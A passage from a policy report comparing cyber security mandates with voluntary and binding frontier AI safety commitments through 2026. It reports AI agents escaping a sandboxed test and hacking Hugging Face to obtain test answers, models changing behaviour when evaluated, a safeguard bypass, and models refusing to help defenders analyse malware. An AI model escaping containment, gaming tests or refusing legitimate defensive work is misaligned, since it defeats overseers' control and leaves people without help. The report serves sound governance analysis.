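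An older comparison by the ratings company BitSight ranked sectors differently. It scored large American companies and put finance and electric utilities above retail and health care, according to eWeek's *Health Care Lags Financial Sector in Security Effectiveness*. Health care did badly in both rankings. Electric utilities, whose standards carry fines and regular audits, did well in the one that covered them. That fits the idea that the quality of a mandate matters more than its existence, but neither ranking accounts for how often attackers target each sector.

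Clinton's complaint about checklists has more support. In the Internet Security Alliance's *ISA's Clinton presses case against traditional regulatory models for securing cyberspace*, he argues that regulation is slow and static, and that it gives firms little incentive to do more than the minimum. Some officials whom Atkins and Lawson interviewed partly agreed, lamenting that mandates encourage a "compliance mentality" in which firms do as little as they can. The Internet Security Alliance's *A Zero Cost Path to American Cybersecurity* (2025) puts the cost of redundant mandates at up to 40 percent of cyber budgets, or roughly $80 billion a year. Some large firms told ISA that compliance takes up 70 percent of their security staff's time.

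A standard security precaution can make a building or a plant less safe. *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) describes control systems that lock an account after three failed passwords. That is sound practice in an office, but in 2023 such lockouts kept operators out of building controls in emergency conditions.

ISA's cost figures concern duplication, which is a reason to merge rules rather than abolish them. If several agencies demand the same evidence from a bank in different formats, the waste comes from the repetition. Biden's officials also made reducing duplication a priority, and ISA's own plan would keep about 75 core regulations out of several hundred.

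Rules also need not be static. TSA rewrote its main pipeline directive within a year, replacing most of the fixed steps with outcomes.

The strongest reply is that many victims lacked basic protections. Some of the water systems that hackers reached in July 2026 still had default passwords. In CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, Jiwon Lim argues that even simple attacks keep succeeding, and that operators already have good advice but aren't required to follow it. She wants enforceable minimum standards, with easier tiers or subsidised help for small firms. She doesn't expect such standards to stop a foreign state. Chinese hackers spent nearly a year inside the control network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and Lim thinks campaigns like that also call for sanctions and indictments.

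Penalties may also make firms share less, since a company that expects a fine has a reason to say little. Clinton's *For the Cyber Public-Private Partnership to Work* quotes Christopher Krebs, a former head of CISA, as saying that the agency depended entirely on industry's trust. Yet utilities themselves report many violations of the grid standards, and nuclear operators speak frankly to INPO even though it is backed by a regulator. INPO keeps those conversations from the public, so confidentiality may matter more than the absence of penalties. Members of Europe's EP3R had trouble sharing confidential information even though the partnership could not punish anyone.

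The second Trump administration has adopted much of ISA's argument. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, says that cyber defence should not become a "costly checklist" and promises to streamline regulations and reduce compliance burdens. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) calls this one of the clearest departures from Biden's 2023 strategy, which had sought additional privacy and cyber security laws. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that every part of the strategy mirrors earlier policy. Both have a point, because Biden's officials wanted to remove duplicate rules but also to add new minimum requirements.

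### Four elements of a working mandate

Mitch and colleagues at the RAND think tank looked for lessons for AI developers in seven American compliance regimes, which set security requirements and check whether firms meet them. The regimes covered the power grid, nuclear plants, chemical plants, health care, payment cards, government contractors who handle classified information, and those who handle other sensitive defence information. The researchers identified four elements that a regime needs, and found that firms complied less where one of them was weak.

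| Element | What it involves | Where it was weak | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Legal authority, staff and expertise | Health care | Investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose |
| Requirements | Clear and current standards | Chemical plants | DHS went more than ten years without updating its cyber guidance, and some plants found it irrelevant |
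| Verification | Independent checks | Defence contractors | Contractors vouched for themselves, and auditors later found basic protections missing |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a licence or contract | The grid before 2007 | Some utilities did not fully follow the standards |

The Pentagon at first let defence contractors certify for themselves that they met its cyber security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they had not applied the required controls consistently. Some had no multifactor authentication. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment to stay eligible for contracts.

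Verification has made the shortfall easier to see. Jablonski and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which 69 percent of contractors claimed to meet the requirements but only 30 percent had passed a verified assessment. If both figures describe the same companies, at least 39 of every 69 claims were unverified. Some of those companies may have met the requirements but been waiting for an assessor.

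Strict verification causes delays. FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, fell so far behind that some federal agencies used unapproved services. Many small firms also told researchers that the Pentagon's rules were a significant barrier to winning defence work, and some did not pursue it.

Mitch and colleagues found no single best way to write the requirements. An order to fence every site that holds dangerous chemicals would make little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling access to the building would protect the chemicals better. But a flexible rule needs inspectors who can judge each company's plan and companies that can write one. Small health care providers have struggled with the risk assessments that federal rules require.

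This comparison is about compliance, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that public data are too limited to show which regimes produce the best security. The claim that all four elements are necessary is also hard to test on their cases. Every regime had each element to some extent, so the cases cannot show whether a regime could do well without one of them.

### Plans, notices and proof

A company can comply fully with a rule that requires the wrong thing. To examine what American policy calls for, Jablonski and colleagues collected 292 federal documents from 2000 to 2025. They sorted each by the kind of duty it creates and the stage at which the duty applies: preparing for an attack, withstanding it, recovering from it, or adapting afterwards. After they set aside broad instructions such as "manage risk", 218 entries remained, of which 139 (64 percent) concerned preparation.

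A separate count covered clauses for systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. Of these 125 clauses, 54 dealt with administrative work, process steps, or incident reporting and coordination, and 39 dealt with items from a list of standard controls. Only 32 (26 percent) set engineering requirements, such as a design that limits the physical damage an attack can do.

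Seven of the eight recovery clauses were about notifying or coordinating with others. An operator could meet them by reporting on time, without showing that it could run its plant by hand, as the town of Braham did to restore its water in July 2026. Of the 46 clauses on withstanding an attack, 40 referred operators to an outside standard. In 28 of those 40, the standard was a general one for office computing, and operators did not have to work out what physical harm a failure would cause.

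These counts have limitations. The researchers started from a chart of Pentagon policies, so defence documents are over-represented, and they did all the coding themselves. Their collection includes voluntary guidance, such as CISA's performance goals, as well as binding rules. They counted how often each kind of duty appears in policy, but one strict engineering rule may protect people better than twenty reporting duties.

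Jablonski and colleagues dislike checklists as much as ISA does, but while ISA wants fewer rules, each shown to be worth its cost, they want more demanding ones. An operator would have to present organised evidence that its system can return to a safe state, and federal subsidies would help pay for the engineering. They describe TSA's proposed permanent rule as a possible step backwards for railways because it would replace an explicit order to separate networks with a programme that each operator designs, a change that ISA members would probably see as an improvement.

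### Why the effect is hard to measure

Serious incidents are rare, so it is hard to tell from incident counts whether a mandate reduced them. Suppose each of 100 pipeline operators has a 1 percent chance of a serious incident every year, and a mandate halves that risk. Over five years, the expected number of incidents falls from 5 to 2.5. But if the mandate did nothing, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of two or fewer incidents. Even if researchers knew the old rate exactly, they would need roughly 20 years of records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, and attackers' methods would change several times in that period.

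Much of the relevant information is also secret. NERC and FERC treat their filings on security penalties as confidential, the public cannot read INPO's grades, and most hacked companies can still choose whether to tell CISA. A new mandate can also distort the record if it includes a duty to report, because recorded incidents will rise just after it starts and make the sector look less safe than before.

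There is also no control group. A mandate usually covers all firms of a certain kind at once, or only the riskiest, so the firms outside it are not a fair comparison. King and Lenox could compare members and non-members of Responsible Care because plants on both sides reported their emissions to the same public register. Cyber security has no such register and no agreed goal. *Defining Success and Mapping the Road Ahead* (2021), an MIT Political Science article about Atkins's work, criticizes Washington for never clearly setting out what its partnership policy should achieve.

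ISA states that no study has ever documented that cyber regulations improve security. That may well be true of outcomes such as successful attacks, but the difficulty of measuring those outcomes would also hide the benefit of a good rule. ISA also proposes that an agency should have to reform or remove any rule whose benefits it cannot show to be worth the cost. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, and with evidence this poor, the side that bears the burden will usually lose. DCMS's figures for the British device law suggest a fairer test, which is to ask how small a reduction in crime would cover the cost and whether that much is plausible.

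Better data could narrow the disagreement, and most of it would not be exotic:

1. **Repeated outside tests.** EPA's inspector general checked 1,062 large water systems for weaknesses in 2024. The same test every year, in sectors with and without mandates, would show whether weaknesses decline faster where rules apply. Weaknesses are far more common than disasters, so researchers would not have to wait 20 years.
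2. **Comparisons at a threshold.** The 2018 water act applies to systems serving more than 3,300 people. A system serving 3,400 is probably much like one serving 3,200, so a sharp difference in security at that line would be good evidence of the act's effect, provided no other rule starts at the same size. The inspector general tested only systems serving at least 50,000, so nobody can make this comparison from those results.
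3. **A phased start.** A regulator could draw lots to decide which operators must comply in the first year and which in the second, which would create a real control group. It would have to defend leaving some operators uncovered for a year, but few agencies have enough inspectors to visit everyone at once anyway.
4. **A complete incident record.** CISA's unfinished reporting rule would supply part of this, if researchers can see the reports.

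Costs also need to be measured, and ISA has asked the government to build a national model of cyber risk that would track compliance costs by sector and the return on regulations and other investments. Combined with outside tests, such a model could show whether a dollar a small water utility spends on a mandated assessment does more good than a dollar of the subsidy Chung proposed.

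## What frontier AI companies have promised and how far they kept it

British ministers justified regulating smart devices by counting how many manufacturers followed a voluntary code. The equivalent evidence for frontier AI is the developers' record of keeping their promises. Since 2023, the leading developers have signed two sets of commitments at governments' request, published their own safety frameworks and, in September 2026, signed the Accord.

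| Arrangement | Who signed | Main promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | Eight measures on testing, security and public trust | Nobody | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies from several countries | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too risky | Nobody, though anyone can see whether a framework exists | Reputation |
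| Company safety frameworks, since 2023 | Each developer writes its own | Test for named dangers and add safeguards as models improve | Mostly the developer | Reputation, plus a penalty where a state law applies |
| The Accord, 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | Reputation |

On the scale of bindingness set out earlier, all four are public pledges, one step above guidance. Where a state has codified the frameworks, they have moved up the scale to plans that companies must keep by law.

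### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed, along with three younger firms that specialised in AI: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Inflection. Eight more companies, including IBM and the chip maker Nvidia, joined that September. The companies promised to:

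1. have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangers, including biological, chemical and cyber risks (a practice called red-teaming)
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
6. publish what their models can and cannot do
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
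8. apply AI to large problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's controls on its use.

The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it exempted a new model that only matched its rivals. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

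In 2023, the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed binding requirements on developers, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear how much force the promises would have without legislation. They also noted that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. A company could therefore find a dangerous ability, release the model anyway and still keep its word. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement.

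### Scoring the signatories

The White House set up no way of monitoring the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, covering whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy, and protects children. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

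The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple scored lowest, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. That commitment had three indicators: cyber security practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. The other 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the Accord.

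Some of the zeros mean little because several signatories largely do not develop models and so had few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues point this out and recommend tailoring commitments to different kinds of company. They also found the 2023 wording so vague that it was often unclear what would count as keeping a promise.

The study scores only what companies disclose publicly, so it can make a company look worse than it is. Companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. The 17 percent may therefore greatly underestimate how many precautions they take.

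The scores can also be too generous because the researchers used only what companies published about themselves, not press reports or leaks. On the day the Accord was signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI had the best score of the 16, and a study of its published documents could not have found those warnings.

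Wang and colleagues measured a gap between what companies promised and what outsiders could see they had done. This is weaker evidence than the British count of devices with default passwords, which testers could check directly. The gap still shows that signing was easy. Only three manufacturers publicly pledged to follow Britain's device code, while most of the best-known American AI developers signed the White House commitments within three months.

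### What the Seoul commitments produced

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The signatories included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China, none of which had signed the White House commitments.

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how they would do this.

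That last promise was easier to check than anything in the 2023 text, since it had a deadline and anyone could see whether a company had published its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. By March 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks, all of them among the 20 Seoul signatories. The deadline probably helped, because several companies published in the last days before the Paris summit.

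Whether a company follows its framework is harder to check than whether it has published one. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google, which had called the March release experimental, replied that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text did not settle whether a public experimental release counts as deployment, and no one had the authority to decide.

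Broader assessments from 2025 and 2026 are also critical. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI developers on their safety practices. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, which may bias its grades, but it gave low grades to companies with very different policies.

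*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. Rost rated the design of developers' voluntary commitments the weakest of the six, but included them because they are what actually governs the most capable models. He made all the ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses. He also cautions that the weakness may come from the companies' decision to make the commitments voluntary and have nothing to do with how capable the models are.

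### Rewriting the frameworks

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, describes how it will test models for it, and lists the safeguards it will have in place if a model shows that ability. The developer writes the framework and can therefore revise it, as the first three companies to publish one have all done.

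OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to allow itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It also removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in the framework and said its usage policies would deal with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (versions given further training for a particular use) and had left this out of its list of changes.

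In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described the change as a clarification of the standard's purpose, while critics said the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list. DeepMind also extended its framework to models that might resist being shut down.

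Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes a full pause depend partly on what competitors are doing. In exchange, the company promised regular public reports on its models' risks, outside review of some of the reports, and a published list of safety goals.

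Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that testing had proved less exact than it had hoped, so a model could neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards were more than one company could achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR understood the reasoning but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

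A company that wrote its rules in 2023, before anyone had much experience with these tests, had good reason to revise them later. TSA rewrote its pipeline directive within a year. But TSA did so as the regulator, whereas AI companies decide whether to relax rules they would have to pay to follow, often when those rules are about to become expensive.

The competition explanation supports part of the critics' case. If competition prevents a developer from keeping a burdensome promise that its rivals have not made, the promise is least reliable when the risks are highest. Before the 2003 blackout, NERC had reached a similar conclusion about the power grid and asked Congress to make its standards mandatory.

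### The Accord of 29 September 2026

The Accord came after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the Accord's title means AI in general. Trump signed it at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, though both had scored points for protecting weights, as had OpenAI, Anthropic and one other company.

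Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should implement four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and companies must also make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
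2. **An internal team** that confirms the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The third and fourth layers go further than the 2023 commitments, which did not provide for regular audits. But the reported text contains nothing specific on protecting model weights, where Wang and colleagues found the least evidence of action.

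The document's "should" is weaker than a regulation's "must". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the document as mandating the four layers, but nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, and that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC is the agency best placed to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

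The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord leaves open whether to codify the measures later, but the companies committed to them regardless.

The Accord had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published a timetable that the companies had agreed with its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

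| Step for each company | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring its own minimum standards for those safeguards into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

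Outsiders will be able to check some of this within weeks, such as whether a company has named an auditor. The substance will be harder to judge because companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, the companies will write those standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to hold a board meeting is only an aim.

The reports also go to the company's own directors, which falls short of public accountability. Rost's test for accountability requires an outside body that can see what a company has done, make the company justify it, and impose consequences. Under the Accord, the directors do all three. They may do it well, since a board committee would find it awkward to ignore a bad audit it had received in writing. But INPO's nuclear inspectors also report to a plant's management, and at Peach Bottom their warnings had little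 effect until the regulator closed the plant.

AI auditors face a further difficulty that pipeline and reactor inspectors do not. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A clean audit may therefore not show how a model behaves outside the audit.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of these arrangements can argue that they work faster than mandates. The Accord's last deadline falls 124 days after the signing. CISA has been working since 2022 on a rule that would only require companies to report incidents, and the grid standards took 46 months to become binding after the blackout. In AI, a rule that took four years to write would arrive several generations of models late. A mandate can be as quick only where an agency has emergency powers like TSA's.

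The second advantage of voluntary measures is flexibility. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that such measures let companies try different approaches and work across countries with different legal systems. The Seoul commitments, for example, covered Chinese, French and Korean developers that no American regulator could easily have reached. Voluntary measures also let a company aim at something other than reducing its legal risk, which addresses the complaint that mandates lead firms to do the minimum.

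However, if each company may interpret a promise in its own way, outsiders cannot compare companies, and a firm that does little can describe its work in the same words as one that does a lot.

The companies also have the advantage of expertise. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Michael Vatis of the FBI made much the same argument about private computer networks in 2000. This is a good reason to let developers help write the standards but a poor one for letting them check their own compliance, since the Accord assumes that outside auditors can do that.

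The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that developers built many of today's practices before any law required them. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and twelve companies had one by March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum gave its members a place to exchange information on dangers. Legislators could later start from existing documents, much as TSA started from its own pipeline guidelines. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard.

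We cannot tell from that record how much the promises changed what companies did. Anthropic wrote its framework before the Seoul summit, and might have written it even without the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they did differently. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord requires such a report.

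Critics doubt that better promises would be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The signatories disagree about what comes next. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it a start. OpenAI has asked for a lasting federal framework that builds on the laws California, New York and Illinois have passed. A rival would find it harder to gain by abandoning a safeguard if every developer had to keep it.

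## Binding AI rules and the incidents of 2026

The laws OpenAI wants Congress to build on are already binding or soon will be. California has required the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The US government has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

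### Rules adopted before any disaster

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
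| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model. For the most capable models, also test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

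The thresholds measure the computing used to train a model, counted in operations, each a single arithmetic step. The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), notes that no other state had required annual independent audits.

California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just meeting the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

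None of these governments was responding to an AI disaster. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener and convened an expert advisory group. SB 53 enacted the group's recommendations and passed with votes from both parties, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 around the end of May 2026, before the year's best-known incident. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The laws' modest content helped them pass, as it had with Britain's device law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the leading developers already did some of each.

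### From company promise to legal duty

SB 53 is a clear case of codification. Each large developer must write, publish and implement a company-wide safety framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also describe independent assessments, internal governance, incident response plans, and the security of unreleased model weights.

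Most of the affected companies had voluntarily adopted a framework before the law required one, but a company that ignores its framework now breaks the law. The requirement on model weights may matter most for the many signatories of the 2023 White House commitments that scored zero on protecting weights. Any of them that qualify as large developers must now describe how they protect weights.

Under SB 53, the developer still writes its own framework and can rewrite it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That rule would have made it riskier for OpenAI to leave a dropped testing requirement off its list of changes, as it did in April 2025. But companies can still loosen their frameworks. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause training.

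The arrangement resembles the 2018 water act, which lets utilities write their own plans. Most of the utilities EPA inspected were violating that act. California has one advantage over EPA because the frameworks are public, so a competitor or journalist can compare them with what a company does. The obvious weakness is that California requires no independent check. Only Illinois requires audits, and those begin in 2028. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

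A bill drafted in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would bring similar requirements to the federal level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the bill's framework requirements closely tracked those in the state laws, including an annual review and the 30-day limit for publishing changes. Similarly, in Europe, a provider can show that it meets the AI Act by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, that calls for makers of the most capable models to adopt a safety and security framework.

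### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that it alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. The Trump administration had mostly avoided regulating AI until then. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, date the change in its approach to that release.

In early June President Trump signed an executive order on defending federal networks against AI-powered attacks. It set up a classified process for evaluating frontier models' cyber capabilities and invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Taking part was voluntary, and Trump specified that the order did not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

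On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, a public version with added safeguards. Amazon had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. American export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, which is probably why blocking customers abroad wasn't enough. The department lifted the controls on 1 July, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for grading jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

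OpenAI then said the government had asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the model widely available on 9 July, after talks about its safeguards.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, though the administration denies that it is running one. The June order neither requires companies to get permission nor penalizes them for acting without it, as a licensing system would. But after 12 June every developer knew that the Commerce Department could cut off all of a model's customers at short notice. A prudent company would seek approval first, and OpenAI's delay suggests that it thought so too.

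If this is a licensing regime, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to the companies under it. A nuclear operator can read the NRC's requirements and challenge a decision through a set procedure. The administration had not published its AI framework by October, when Democrats in Congress were pressing for it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Developers therefore cannot be sure what will satisfy the government or whether their rivals face the same test, and outsiders cannot tell whether the process makes models safer.

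The episode does show how much standing authority matters. Commerce needed no new law, just as TSA needed none after Colonial. Both acted quickly, and Commerce acted before any disaster, in response to a warning about what the models could do. TSA's directives, however, put the same duties on about 100 operators, and an oversight board had to ratify them. The export controls applied to one company for 19 days and ended in a negotiated settlement.

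In July the White House was also reviewing a proposal for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body that would be voluntary at first and compulsory once its safety assessments proved reliable. Such a body would have been much like NERC, the electricity industry's standards organisation. The Accord that Trump signed with six companies in September instead relies on each company's own auditor.

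### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed a serious breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack, in tens of thousands of actions.

Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the two companies' statements. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack computer systems, so its researchers had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. They had also confined the agents to an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without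 any human telling them to.

The attack on Hugging Face was, as far as anyone knows, the first cyber attack that AI systems not yet available to the public had carried out by themselves. Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, but a victim with less expertise might have fared worse. The leading American models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack, because studying malicious code looks much like writing it, so the staff used a Chinese model instead. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models instead, and argued that they would then have to do more of the work of defending people.

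AI safety researchers had long warned of such a breach, and some had said governments would do nothing until there was a "Three Mile Island for AI". Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for developers, called the breach a wake-up call about losing control of AI. Jake Williams, a security researcher, strongly suspected a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to secure its own test.

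The right response to the breach depends on facts that OpenAI has not published. Arnold and Llerena list some of them: how hard the isolated environment was to escape, how strongly the instructions pushed the agents to succeed at any cost, how long the breach lasted before anyone noticed, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. If the isolation was weak, the natural remedy is a security standard for laboratories, like those that already exist for power stations. If it was strong, the case for limits on the models themselves is much better. Either finding would support a binding rule of some sort.

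### Why the law did not require a report

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term in the same way. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the breach arguably fell outside this definition.

The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The breach caused nothing like that. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer, and it applies only if three conditions hold at once:

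1. **The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** The agents did get past the controls. But deception suggests an attempt to hide something, and public accounts do not show whether the agents tried to conceal what they were doing or simply used every available means of finishing the task.
2. **This happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.** The agents were in a test, but it measured hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment. OpenAI had not designed it to find out whether they would attack a real company. This condition is probably met.
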